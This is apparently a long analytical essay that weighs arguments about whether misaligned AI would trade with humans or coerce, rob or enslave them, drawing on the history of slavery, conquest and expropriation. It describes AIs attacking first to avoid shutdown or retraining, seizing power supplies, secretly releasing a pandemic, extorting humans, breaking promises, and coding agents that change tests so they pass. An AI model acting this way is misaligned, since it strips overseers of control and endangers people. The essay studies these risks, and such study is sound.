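West's account of people as "lazy" doesn't fit the Holocaust. Nazi leaders aimed to kill Jews, so no machine or cheaper source of labour could have replaced the victims. West explained religious torture by the desire for power. That desire may also explain much of the Gulag, but it doesn't explain well why the Nazis murdered people who posed no threat and were making uniforms for the German army.

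Rulers can also ignore waste because other people pay for it. Suppose a policy costs a country 1,000 a year and its ruler bears 1 percent of that, or 10. If the fear it creates is worth 11 to him, he will keep it, even though the country loses far more than he gains. A planter who ran his estate this badly would have gone bankrupt, but Stalin could cover the camps' losses from the rest of the economy. After he died in 1953, the new leaders could blame the waste on him, and they had reason to fear a police system that might be turned on them.

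Destroying labour can't have helped Germany in the war, but it would probably have lost anyway, because it was fighting countries with far more people and industry. Its defeat is therefore weak evidence that war eventually punishes wasteful governments, which is one way the efficiency claim could be defended. The Soviet Union, one of those countries, won while running the Gulag and kept it for another eight years.

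## Would capable AI find trade cheaper than coercion?

Slave owners used force because it cost them less than wages. Several writers on AI expect a capable AI to find trading with humans cheaper than coercing them. If so, humans could be fairly safe even around an AI that cared nothing about them, because it would cooperate to serve its own goals, which is called instrumental cooperation. This matters because nobody yet knows how to reliably prevent an AI from being misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals other than those its makers intend.

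### Barnett's case for trade

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, doubts that any single AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise (*Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a collection of short forum posts). Barnett expects misaligned AIs to campaign for legal rights instead, then get jobs and buy what they want.

Barnett's example is an AI of roughly human ability whose only goal is to make paperclips. Theft would be a poor way to get them, because the authorities might catch the AI and switch it off. If it could own property, it could earn money and buy paperclips openly. But under current law, AIs belong to whoever controls them and can't own anything. In *AI welfare vs. AI rights*, Barnett calls this legal status "functionally equivalent to slavery".

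This argument relies on a state strong enough to punish the AI. Slave owners faced no such punishment, because the law protected them and punished enslaved people who ran away. The paperclip maker is more like a would-be thief in a well-policed town, and most people in that position find work a better option than robbery. The history of slavery becomes more relevant if AIs grow strong enough to shape the law or ignore it.

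### A prisoner's dilemma

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein develop a similar argument with game theory in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They begin with the owner of a misaligned AI, who will want to switch it off or retrain it. An AI that shares 40 percent of its owner's goals is worth much less than a replacement that shares 80 percent. The AI can foresee this, so it has a reason to strike first, and humans can foresee that in turn. "Attack" in the game means trying to disable the other side for good. Salib and Goldstein give these payoffs:

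| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AI gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Humans face the same payoffs, so each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if both held back.

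With a law against deleting AIs, one version of the game ends in an arrangement that is peaceful but exploitative, and the peace is fragile. Humans make the AI work for them, keep 3,500 and leave it 1,500. The AI obeys because a war would bring it only 1,000. But if a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans couldn't give the AI more than 1,000 without ending up with less than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone, and if they left it alone, it would attack.

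Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue. Courts can enforce a deal to swap a vaccine for computing time, but not a promise not to destroy humanity, because no court would be left if the promise were broken. In their model, each deal gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have got from a successful attack.

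That total leaves out discounting, the usual preference for having things sooner. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more rounds, but it also limits the value of even endless trade. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, one deal a year forever is worth 63. Endless trade would be worth more than 5,000 only if the AI's discount rate were below about 0.06 percent per round. If the two sides made a deal every day, that would be about 24 percent a year, which is an easy condition to meet. The argument therefore works if trade is frequent or very valuable compared with what the AI could seize.

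Fear could still cause a war. Suppose trade is worth 6,000 to each side. An AI that trades while humans attack gets nothing, so trading is better only if the AI thinks humans are at least 50 percent likely not to attack. Salib and Goldstein accept that both sides might attack, but think legal rights for AI would help by signalling that humans intend to trade.

### The slave owner's option

In this game, an AI can take from humans only by an attack that ends all future dealings, whereas a slave owner could take from the same people every year. Repeated dealings make trade better for the AI than a single attack, but not better than slavery. Suppose a deal creates 6 units of value, which the AI and the humans split equally. If the AI uses force instead, the total falls to 5, but the AI keeps 4 after paying for guards. It then earns 1 unit more per round than it would by trading, which adds up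 to 1,667 units after 1,667 rounds.

Free trade would produce more in total, but that wouldn't change the AI's choice, just as the huge losses that Hornbeck and Logan attribute to American slavery didn't change the planters'. The AI would free people for selfish reasons only if it ended up with more itself.

Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade prevents violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are good reasons to think that trading partners fight less, but they provide little evidence about how trade affects third parties. European merchants and African rulers traded peacefully for centuries, and much of their trade was in captives. AIs could likewise keep their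 contracts with one another, or with a few powerful companies, while harming everyone else.

### Thompson's three cases

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) lets the AI take from the same people repeatedly. His AI far surpasses any human, gives human welfare no weight, and needs zinc to make paperclips, but humans own the zinc. As long as a government can punish theft and finds it worthwhile to do so, the AI buys the zinc. Thompson then considers three situations without that protection.

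**Rival AIs.** Several AIs each dominate an area, and people can move between them. An AI that takes everything will see people leave, so it may prefer to skim a little every year. Suppose stealing brings in 100 units of zinc in the first year and 10 a year afterwards, while skimming brings in 40 every year. Thompson's condition for skimming is:

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

S is the amount the AI gets from stealing in the first year, s is the amount it gets from stealing each year after people have left, and T is the amount it gets from skimming. δ is the value the AI puts on a unit next year relative to a unit today. Here the AI skims if δ is at least 60/90, or about 0.67, which doesn't require much patience.

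**A monopolist AI** rules everywhere, and nobody can leave. If it took everything, people would have no reason to produce much the next year, so it taxes them and leaves them enough to keep working. The same formula applies, where T is the tax and s is what the AI can take once people produce less.

The AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no interest in next year's output. People respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves nothing worth stealing. If the AI wants more zinc, it has to trade on credit, paying now for later delivery. Suppose the zinc is worth 80 to the AI on delivery, and ignoring humans to do something else is worth 60 now. The AI will pay if it values later delivery at least 75 percent as much as immediate delivery.

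The AI trades only in the third case. In the other two, where it has rivals or a monopoly, Thompson assumes that taking without payment always brings in more than trade, so the AI only has to decide how much to take. He calls the monopolist a "rational autocrat" and says an AI that enslaved people would be a "rational slave-owner", with reason to give its "human assets" food, healthcare and education. His model therefore gives some reason to think that a powerful AI wouldn't destroy humanity, even if it coerced people.

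The history of slavery partly supports the first case, since slaves near Pennsylvania and serfs in western Europe got better terms because they had a chance of escape. But lords in eastern Europe got governments to return runaways, and in 1850 the US Congress strengthened the law that made free states hand back escaped slaves. Rival AIs could likewise agree to return people who escaped. Competition between buyers in the American slave market didn't help slaves either, since the seller got the money from a higher bid. Rivalry between AIs would protect people only if those people could move when they chose.

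Thompson expects the monopolist to be patient because a digital mind has no natural lifespan. But patience protects workers only when they are expensive to replace. Planters in the Caribbean and the American South both invested for the long term. Many Caribbean sugar planters worked people to death and bought new captives, while Southern planters, who could not legally import captives after 1807, profited from births. An AI that could build a robot for less than it cost to keep a person healthy would have no financial reason to keep the person healthy, however patient it was. Thompson also says self-interest would protect people from "gratuitous" cruelty, but American overseers whipped slaves because it made them work faster.

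The third case fits slavery worst. Thompson argues that an AI can't steal zinc that nobody has made yet, but slavery forces people to make things. In the Congo, armed guards held villagers' families hostage until the men had collected rubber from the forest. Thompson bases his model on research about bandits and producers in west central Africa, where raiders who found little to steal could capture the producers instead. That region sent more captives into the Atlantic slave trade than any other.

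### How cheaply could an AI coerce people?

Coercion was most profitable when workers were valuable, couldn't leave and were easy to supervise. A much more capable AI would probably find people easy to supervise. With cameras and sensors, it could measure what each worker did every minute, even on the scattered strips of land that Russian landlords couldn't watch. Coercion, which Acemoglu and Wolitzky call "guns", would therefore be cheap.

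Escaping might also be hard. Runaway slaves could hide in towns, mountains and forests because the people hunting them couldn't look everywhere. An AI that controlled phone networks, roads and drones could find most people quickly. The best remaining hope would be a government or rival AI that was willing to protect runaways and strong enough to do it.

An AI might be able to pay people with things that cost it almost nothing. When a planter paid a worker a dollar, he had a dollar less. Salib and Goldstein suggest that an AI could pay in vaccine formulas, which it can copy for free. If a day's work is worth 100 to the AI and the information it gives in return costs it 1, coercion could save it at most 1, so coercion might not be worthwhile even if guards were very cheap. This is the best reason to think an AI would behave differently from a slave owner.

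Trade in information has limits, because people also need food, energy and housing, and an AI may want the same land and electricity for itself. An AI also couldn't sell the same formula twice to people who share it with one another.

### When nobody needs human work

All this assumes that the AI wants people to work. Salib and Goldstein argue that it might for a long time, even after it becomes better than humans at everything. Their example is a lawyer, Alice, who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. An accountant, Betty, needs a full hour and charges $300. Half an hour of Alice's time is worth $500, so she hires Betty. Betty has what economists call a comparative advantage, because she gives up less by doing the job even though she is worse at it.

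An AI can copy itself, so its scarce resource would probably be computer chips or energy rather than time. Suppose repairing a server takes the AI an hour of chip time that it would rather spend on mathematics. A person can do the repair without using any chips, so the AI gains by hiring one. Now suppose electricity is scarce. The repair takes the AI 5 units of electricity, but supplying the person with food, heat and transport takes 20, so the AI will do the job itself. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI in this position would want to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

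Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that people can earn enough to live on. A farm horse's work was still worth something in 1950, but less than it cost to keep the horse, so farmers sold many horses for slaughter.

Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, argues in *We don't trade with ants* (2023) that humans don't trade with ants because they can't tell ants what to do or what the ants would get for it. People often say the reason is that ants have nothing to offer, and that a powerful AI wouldn't trade with humans for the same reason. Grace thinks ants have plenty to offer. She estimates that a million ants eat about $3 worth of sugar a day and would work for $5. They could clean the floor of a small cafeteria and reach the insides of pipes much more easily than people can. An AI could talk to humans, so the obstacle to trading with ants wouldn't apply.

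Language isn't enough to bring about trade, though, since slaves and owners could talk to each other. Language also makes coercion easier, because it lets people give orders. One of Grace's examples of a useful message to ants is "go over there and we won't kill you", which is closer to a threat than an offer. Grace also concedes that humans may eventually be less useful to AI than ants could be to humans.

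If human work became worthless, an AI would have no reason to enslave people, but it would also have no commercial reason to feed them. Similarly, some American owners freed old slaves who could no longer work, to save the cost of keeping them. Maryland responded by barring owners from freeing anyone too old or weak to earn a living.

The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz considered a wider version of this danger in 2018, in work cited in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025). They examined what might happen if AIs could both do people's jobs and multiply quickly. Competition for resources could make basic necessities too expensive for humans and leave them too weak to defend their property, which would by then be their main source of income.

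Barnett expects most people to end up living on investments and government benefits, as retired people do. Barnett also thinks AIs would have little reason to attack a group that had become weak and unimportant, and compares humans in that position to today's hunter-gatherers, who rarely stand in anyone's way. But being harmless didn't protect hunter-gatherers in Australia and the Americas, whom settlers killed or drove out when they wanted the land. An AI might still leave human property alone to keep its own property safe, as Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights*.

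### Do people cooperate because it pays?

Barnett's argument draws on how humans treat each other. He thinks people with very different aims live together peacefully mainly because laws and institutions make peace more advantageous than crime. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, disputed this in a long exchange with Barnett. He thinks most people never seriously consider robbing or killing anyone, so they never weigh the risks. In his view, they have an innate drive to do what the people they respect approve of. He roughly estimates that about 1 percent of people are sociopaths who lack that drive, and that the other 99 percent keep them in check. He argues that in a society of only sociopaths, the police and judges would also look for chances to cheat.

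Byrnes applies this to the paperclip maker. Owning property would let it make more paperclips, but it might make even more if it also secretly released a pandemic that removed humans who were in its way. It would go ahead if the expected gain outweighed the risk of getting caught, and he suggests it might accept a 40 percent risk.

Barnett replied that people avoid such schemes mostly because the schemes fail, and that cheating spreads when it works. Many students, for example, now use ChatGPT for essays they would once have written themselves. People invented contract law and property because they were useful, not because of human biology, so AIs facing similar problems might adopt them for the same reason.

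The history of slavery partly supports both Barnett and Byrnes. Most slaveholders weren't sociopaths. Many who bought and whipped slaves also paid their debts, kept their word to other planters and went to church. Their drive to follow norms protected only those whom the norms covered. This fits Barnett's view that the rules matter more than the character of the people who live under them. But the drive Byrnes describes helps explain how the rules changed. Once opposing slavery became a way to show good character, hundreds of thousands of people who had nothing to gain signed petitions against it. If AIs felt no such pull, humans under their control couldn't count on a movement of sympathetic AIs to free them.

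Barnett also relied on the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that two rational sides can usually find a settlement that both prefer to war. Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with a war that would destroy 20 percent of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side would expect 40 percent from the war, so both gain from any peaceful split that gives each more than that. But if the AI were 95 percent likely to win, it would expect 76 percent from the war and humans only 4. It could then demand almost 96 percent in return for peace. Byrnes called such settlements extortion and pointed out that the AI could return later and demand more.

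Barnett answered that even then, humans would probably be better off than if AI had never existed, because AIs would make the economy so much larger. Four percent of an economy a hundred times the present size would be four times everything humans have now. That is a fair reply to the first demand but a weaker one to the later demands, since the AI's advantage would probably keep growing.

### Would a superintelligence keep its promises?

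Humans might try to make a deal with the AI while they could still switch it off. They could let it grow into a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, in return for a promise to spend part of its resources on them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the superintelligence wouldn't honour the deal.

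Yudkowsky and Soares give two reasons to doubt that an AI would keep its promise. First, humans have feelings about honour because ancestors who kept their word got more chances to cooperate, and a general dislike of cheating evolved more easily than an exact sense of when cheating is advantageous. AI training works differently and is unlikely to produce the same feelings. Second, nobody can punish the AI for breaking the promise once it is superintelligent. They compare this with European powers that broke treaties with Native American nations once those nations could no longer resist.

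Some AIs might sincerely intend to keep the promise, but humans couldn't tell which. Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of a used car that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. A buyer who can't inspect the car should pay $8,000 only if there is at least an 80 percent chance that it works. Humans would have to judge how an AI will think after it has become far more intelligent, which is much harder than inspecting a car. Two AIs might be able to verify each other's promises. Yudkowsky and Soares describe simple programs that read each other's code and cooperate only after proving that the other will do the same. Humans can't read an AI that well, so they could be left out of bargains that AIs make with each other.

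Slavery offers some support for this pessimism. Slaves who paid for their freedom had to trust their owners to keep the agreement, except in places such as Cuba, where the law held owners to an agreed price. Some owners did keep their word, though usually to people they knew personally. Humans bargaining with a superintelligence would have no stronger third party to enforce the deal, unless rival AIs did so.

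Salib and Goldstein largely agree about very powerful AIs, and write that humans would be "dead either way", with or without AI rights. Their proposal is for AIs of middling power, which could do great damage but might lose a war. They admit that such an AI could use its earnings to become more powerful and then attack. To prevent this, they would forbid AIs to invest in weapons or to improve themselves without human oversight. They also want humans to develop a way to shut AIs down. It wouldn't have to be completely reliable, because even a moderate chance that it worked would make an attack risky for the AI.

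### Would AI workers without rights shirk?

Salib and Goldstein also apply the economics of slavery to humans owning AIs. In *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, a post for the Windfall Trust, they argue that AIs that can't keep what they earn will put in little effort and invent little, and that companies will keep them away from the most valuable work whenever it would help a competitor. They cite the growth that followed the end of Russian serfdom, and East German energy workers who were less than half as productive as West German ones. They also cite the Soviet Union's private plots, which made up about 3 percent of its sown land but produced 40 to 60 percent of its food.

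Some of this evidence is about central planning more than coercion. The private plots also look more productive than they were, because families used them for potatoes, vegetables and animals, and often fed the animals with fodder from the collective farms. The American South is the obvious counterexample, since slaves working in gangs produced more than free workers would have. Salib and Goldstein say slaveholders resisted technology that would have reduced the need for slaves, but slaveholders eagerly adopted better seed and the cotton gin, which made slaves more valuable.

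Salib and Goldstein concede that unfree labour was "often immensely profitable" for the people who controlled it, and think this is why it lasted so long. AI companies would have a similar incentive to keep control, because freeing AIs would mean giving up income now for growth that mostly benefits others later. Salib and Goldstein suppose that AIs with rights might end up consuming half of all resources. Humans would then break even only when the economy was twice as large as it would otherwise have been, which would take about 36 years if free AIs raised annual growth from 3 percent to 5.

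AIs have so far shown little sign of needing wages to work well. As of late 2026, AI agents with no pay or rights often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. They also make discoveries. In 2025, Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needed.

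Coding agents sometimes write a program that passes the tests without solving the problem, or change the tests. This looks like shirking, but the usual explanation is that training rewarded them for passing tests. If so, better training is more likely to fix it than wages are.

Salib and Goldstein could reply that their argument is about future AIs with stronger goals, and that an AI could hold back its best work without anyone noticing. Both points are reasonable, and there is no paid AI workforce to compare today's agents with. But companies can shape what an AI wants through training, whereas slave owners enslaved people who already wanted to be free.

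The philosopher Adam Bales (2024) argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that designing AIs to serve humans willingly would violate the AIs' autonomy if they had moral status, meaning that their interests mattered in their own right. Even if he is right, an AI that wanted to do its work would have no reason to shirk, and its owner would have no economic reason to free it.

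## Would AI protect human property to protect its own?

Trade would protect humans only while AIs wanted something from them. Guive Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI labs, argues that sharing a system of property law with AIs would protect humans even if their work were worthless. Salib and Goldstein assume that AIs will want to hire people, but the humans in Assadi's future live entirely on their investments. He thinks AIs that held property under the same law as humans would leave those investments alone, because robbing one group of owners would make every other owner fear for their own property.

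### Why nobody robs Alaska

Alaska is worth roughly $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights and would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because a seizure would destroy trust in property rights everywhere. People work and invest less when they expect to lose what they own, so the states that seized the property would also find less to buy.

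The arithmetic supports him. If some 340 million other Americans divided Alaska among themselves, each would get about $3,000. Americans own roughly $500,000 each on average, so they would lose more than they gained if the seizure cut the value of what they already own by 1 percent.

AIs could do a similar calculation. If humans own 10 percent of the world's wealth and the AIs seize that share and divide it in proportion to what each already owns, an AI with 90 units ends up with 100. The robbery then pays only if it adds less than a 10 percent chance that the AI will later lose everything. If humans own 1 percent, the limit is 1 percent. As the human share shrinks, AIs have less to gain, so a smaller risk is enough to deter them, provided they believe that robbing humans would endanger their own property.

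### The three alternatives

The argument fails if AIs could switch to a different system that suited them better, so Assadi tries to rule out three.

A single dominant AI would have no other owners to reassure. One might emerge if AIs improved their own software very quickly. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth have modelled this using r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of total research takes half as long as the last when r is 2, so progress explodes, and about 40 percent longer than the last when r is 0.5, so progress slows. Assadi thinks r may be about 50 percent likely to exceed 1, but he puts the chance of an explosion at only 5 to 10 percent because AIs would also have to produce all their own data.

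He expects AIs to join the economy gradually instead, because their abilities are so uneven. Some of his evidence is out of date. At the start of 2026 he wrote that AIs weren't ready to replace junior programmers, but they now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. The law on AI property has changed much more slowly.

The second alternative is that AIs coordinate so well that they can rob humans together and trust one another to stop there. Assadi answers that even rational parties fail to agree when one hides information or can't be held to a promise. Two AIs might jointly build a third to enforce their deal, but one of them could hide a back door in it. He adds that a difference in skill doesn't usually lead to robbery. His example is that Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on the beach, but doesn't take his ice cream. The example is weak because the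 police would protect the man, and Amazon doesn't control the police. AIs that owned most of the world's wealth might have great influence over whoever enforced the law.

The third alternative is property rights for AIs only. Assadi sees no reason for all AIs to unite against all humans when mixed alliances are possible. He thinks denying AIs rights would make a division between humans and AIs more likely, and cites the massacre of French people in Haiti after its slaves had won their freedom. He may be right, but "AIs only" is a very simple rule, and AIs might not need much skill at coordination to agree on it.

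### Filan's objections

In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a February 2026 podcast episode, Daniel Filan doubted the comparison with Alaska. Other Americans are in much the same position as Alaskans, so they can easily imagine losing their own property next. But AIs that do all the useful work would differ sharply from humans who do none. The AIs could agree that only producers may own things, and no working AI would lose its property.

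Assadi replied that working AIs will become obsolete too. If a model with savings helps to establish that owners who produce nothing can be robbed, it puts its own savings at risk once newer models can do its job better. Dwarkesh Patel, in *Give AIs a stake in the future*, similarly compares humans to American retirees, who receive roughly a fifth of the income of well-paid workers through taxes. Few workers would give that much to strangers by choice, but they expect to grow old themselves, and retirees can vote.

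Filan then imagined AIs that could never become obsolete and made up 60 percent of the workforce. Assadi thought that robbing humans might provoke a strike by the weaker AIs that made up the other 40 percent. Filan replied that the strongest AIs could destroy the weaker ones and run more copies of themselves on the same computers. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs might wreck the computers first, and that small, cheap models might always suit simple jobs better.

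Assadi's best reply is that AIs could become obsolete too, but it works only if AIs take the robbery of humans to show that owners who produce nothing lose their property. Every AI would then have something to fear. If AIs conclude instead that only humans lose their property, no AI has reason to fear losing its own when it becomes obsolete.

Filan also asked why people who expect to share the world with more powerful AIs don't stop killing pigs, to set a better example. Assadi said that most people have never thought about it, and that animals, in return, don't follow any rule against killing. But Filan's impression was that most people who work on AI risk, who certainly have thought about it, still eat meat. Assadi said he would consider becoming a vegetarian again.

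Filan also worried that once one AI seized some human property, the others would have less reason to hold back. He imagined that each AI had a 0.5 percent chance of doing so. With 200 such AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, though he thought AIs might police one another to protect the system. He puts the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10 percent if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

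### War Communism

Assadi's main historical evidence is War Communism, the Soviet policy of 1918 to 1921. The Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, seized grain from peasants and suppressed private trade. Harrison and Markevich (2012), in *Russia's Home Front, 1914-1922*, measure the collapse that followed, with output in 1913 set at 100:

| Year | Farming | Large-scale industry | Small-scale industry | Income per head |
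|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1917 | 80 | 73 | 78 | 77 |
| 1918 | 61 | 31 | 74 | 47 |
| 1919 | 53 | 17 | 49 | 41 |
| 1921 | 45 | 16 | 49 | 37 |

Russia was also fighting a civil war, but the economy shrank fastest in 1918, before the heaviest fighting. Large factories, which the state took over early, did much worse that year than small workshops, although the factories had also lost their war orders. Even in provinces that saw no fighting, the area peasants sowed fell by 12 percent between 1917 and 1919. Harrison and Markevich think that confiscation and rule by decree were probably the "first cause" of the disruption. Harrison adds in *Russia's national income in war and revolution, 1913-1928* that the government intensified these policies as the civil war wound down in 1920, and that they contributed to the famine of 1921.

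This is good evidence that robbing producers destroys production. But the humans in Assadi's future produce nothing. Their closest equivalents in Russia were the aristocrats who lived on rents, and the Bolsheviks and the peasants took their estates first. Harrison and Markevich describe how this won the Bolsheviks some loyalty from the peasants. Within a year the government was seizing the peasants' grain too, but the seizure of the estates hadn't frightened the peasants into defending the aristocrats. More intelligent AIs might foresee that their own property could be taken next.

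The Bolsheviks gave up War Communism when sailors at Kronstadt and peasants in Tambov threatened a new civil war. Economic collapse had not persuaded them to stop, and Stalin later returned to similar policies.

### Conquest in India and Mexico

Assadi also argues that conquerors rarely take everything. Britain left Indian princes in charge of about two-fifths of India, and the ruler of Hyderabad kept his state until independent India annexed it in 1948. In the 1840s and 1850s the governor-general, Lord Dalhousie, annexed several Indian states, some of them because he refused to recognise adopted heirs. Other rulers and landowners felt the fear that Assadi describes, and their alarm helped cause the rebellion of 1857. The following year Queen Victoria promised to respect the princes' rights. In Mexico, Spain let its allies in Tlaxcala keep land and govern themselves, and granted an estate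 to a daughter of the Aztec emperor Moctezuma.

The conquerors needed these people's help to govern, and treated ordinary people much worse. Spanish settlers forced Mexican villagers to pay tribute and to work, while the population fell by perhaps 80 to 90 percent in a century, mostly from disease. A famine in Bengal in 1769 and 1770 killed millions of people by most estimates, yet the East India Company collected more tax there in 1771 than in 1768. Humans whom the AIs didn't need would be in the same position as these ordinary people.

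### Cherokee removal

The Cherokees had gone a long way towards joining the American property system. By the late 1820s they had treaties with the United States, a written constitution, courts and farms, and some of them owned slaves. Georgia claimed their land anyway. The Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but the state kept giving it to white citizens by lottery. In 1835 a small group signed a removal treaty that the Cherokee government rejected, and the Senate ratified it by a single vote. Soldiers began forcing out some 16,000 people in 1838, and the usual estimate is that about 4,000 died.

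Assadi blames President Andrew Jackson's racism and the government's failure to keep settlers off Cherokee land. He thinks removal was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because it taught other Native nations not to trust American promises. The Seminoles' resistance gives this view some support. They fought removal from Florida for seven years, in a war that killed about 1,500 American soldiers and cost the government $30 million or more.

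But the people who gained from removal didn't pay most of that cost. *Raid or Trade*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, summarises research by the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney, who found that treaties were frequent and battles rare until about 1830, after which warfare took over. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reports their explanation that before the 1840s, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia, so they preferred to negotiate. Later, a standing army did the fighting at taxpayers' expense. An AI might likewise support robbing humans if other AIs bore most of the risk.

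The number of treaties also makes these dealings look fairer than they were, since a treaty was used against the Cherokees. According to the Independent Institute, Americans had paid about $800 million for Indian land by the twentieth century, but many sellers knew that refusing could mean war.

White Americans still trusted that their property was secure after Georgia's land lottery. The winners could farm their plots or sell them, and planters kept buying land and slaves across the South. They had little reason to fear that the state would take their land next, because it was taking land from Indians.

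### Tasmania

Assadi considers Tasmania the closest case to a total expropriation that made sense for the people who carried it out. Several thousand Aboriginal people lived there when British settlers arrived in 1803. By the mid-1830s the colonial government had moved most of the survivors, about 200 people, to Flinders Island, where most of them died. Many Tasmanians today descend from Aboriginal women who lived with sealers and settlers.

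Assadi gives two reasons why the case of AIs and humans would be different. In Tasmania the gap in technology was enormous, and the colonists and the Tasmanians had never shared a system of property. His further claim, that negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with, is doubtful. In 1831 a government agent, George Augustus Robinson, persuaded the last groups still fighting in the settled districts to lay down their arms. The historian Henry Reynolds argues that they did so in return for promises that the government broke. The governor, George Arthur, later said that the British had made a fatal error by not making a treaty at the outset. But by 1830 there were about 24,000 colonists, and they could take the land without a treaty.

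### Slave law and the fear of being next

Slave societies had the secure property rights that Assadi thinks would keep humans safe, but those rights belonged to slave owners, who could mortgage, insure and inherit people. From 1705, Virginia compensated owners for slaves it executed. In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), the US Supreme Court held that Congress couldn't ban slavery from the western territories, partly because a ban would take owners' property without due process. The Court also ruled in that case that Black Americans couldn't be citizens.

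Property owners in these societies also feared that they would be the next to lose their property, and that fear helped the slave owners. The members of Parliament who insisted on compensation in 1833 could imagine losing their own estates, but not being enslaved. In the United States, race made it even clearer who could be enslaved. When Arkansas ordered free Black residents in 1859 to leave or face enslavement, its white residents had no reason to think they would be next.

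American emancipation is another problem for Assadi, because almost no slaveholders got compensation. If any large expropriation frightens all owners, emancipation should have frightened the owners of factories and railways. Instead, investors roughly doubled the length of the American railway network by 1873. They could see that the government had abolished one kind of property and meant to leave the rest alone.

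Assadi's proposal depends on the same distinction. Under it, AI companies would no longer own their AIs, but everyone's other property would stay safe. In his conversation with Filan, he compared this to the end of slavery and suggested that companies might keep a share of what their AIs earn. If a government can abolish the ownership of AIs without alarming other owners, AIs might be able to abolish humans' property rights without alarming one another.

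### Humans as insiders

Assadi can reply that enslaved people and Tasmanians started outside the property system, whereas humans would start inside it, owning almost everything. AIs would develop under human law and come to rely on it for their own contracts and savings. This is a real advantage that enslaved people lacked.

Even insiders have lost their property. England's monasteries had lived on rents for centuries and were among the country's largest landowners. In 1536 Parliament closed those with an income below £200 a year. The act praised the larger monasteries, but they too were gone by 1540. In 1547 Parliament took the chantries, which were endowments that paid priests to pray for the dead. Both of Filan's objections apply to these seizures, since the government accused the monks of idleness and the first seizure led to others. Landowners bought much of the land and kept it, and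 most of the monks received pensions. German Jews had also been full citizens, and the Nazi government took their property and murdered many of them.

Humans could also lose their position without anyone seizing their property. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, notes that landed aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of politics, but lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years, often peacefully. Newcomers built the factories and kept much of the profit. If newcomers take 1 percent of the original owners' remaining share in each round of investment, the original owners have 37 percent left after a hundred rounds, and if newcomers take half each time, they have less than 1 percent left after seven. Beren thinks people might still live better than they do now, because the economy would be so much larger.

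But if humans own only a small share of the wealth, they may have little influence over the law, and AIs could use the law to take that share. In 1887 Congress began dividing Native American reservations into private plots, which gave many Native Americans individual titles to land for the first time. The government sold much of the remaining land to settlers, and many Native American owners sold their plots or lost them over unpaid taxes. By 1934 Native Americans' land had shrunk from 138 million acres to 48 million.
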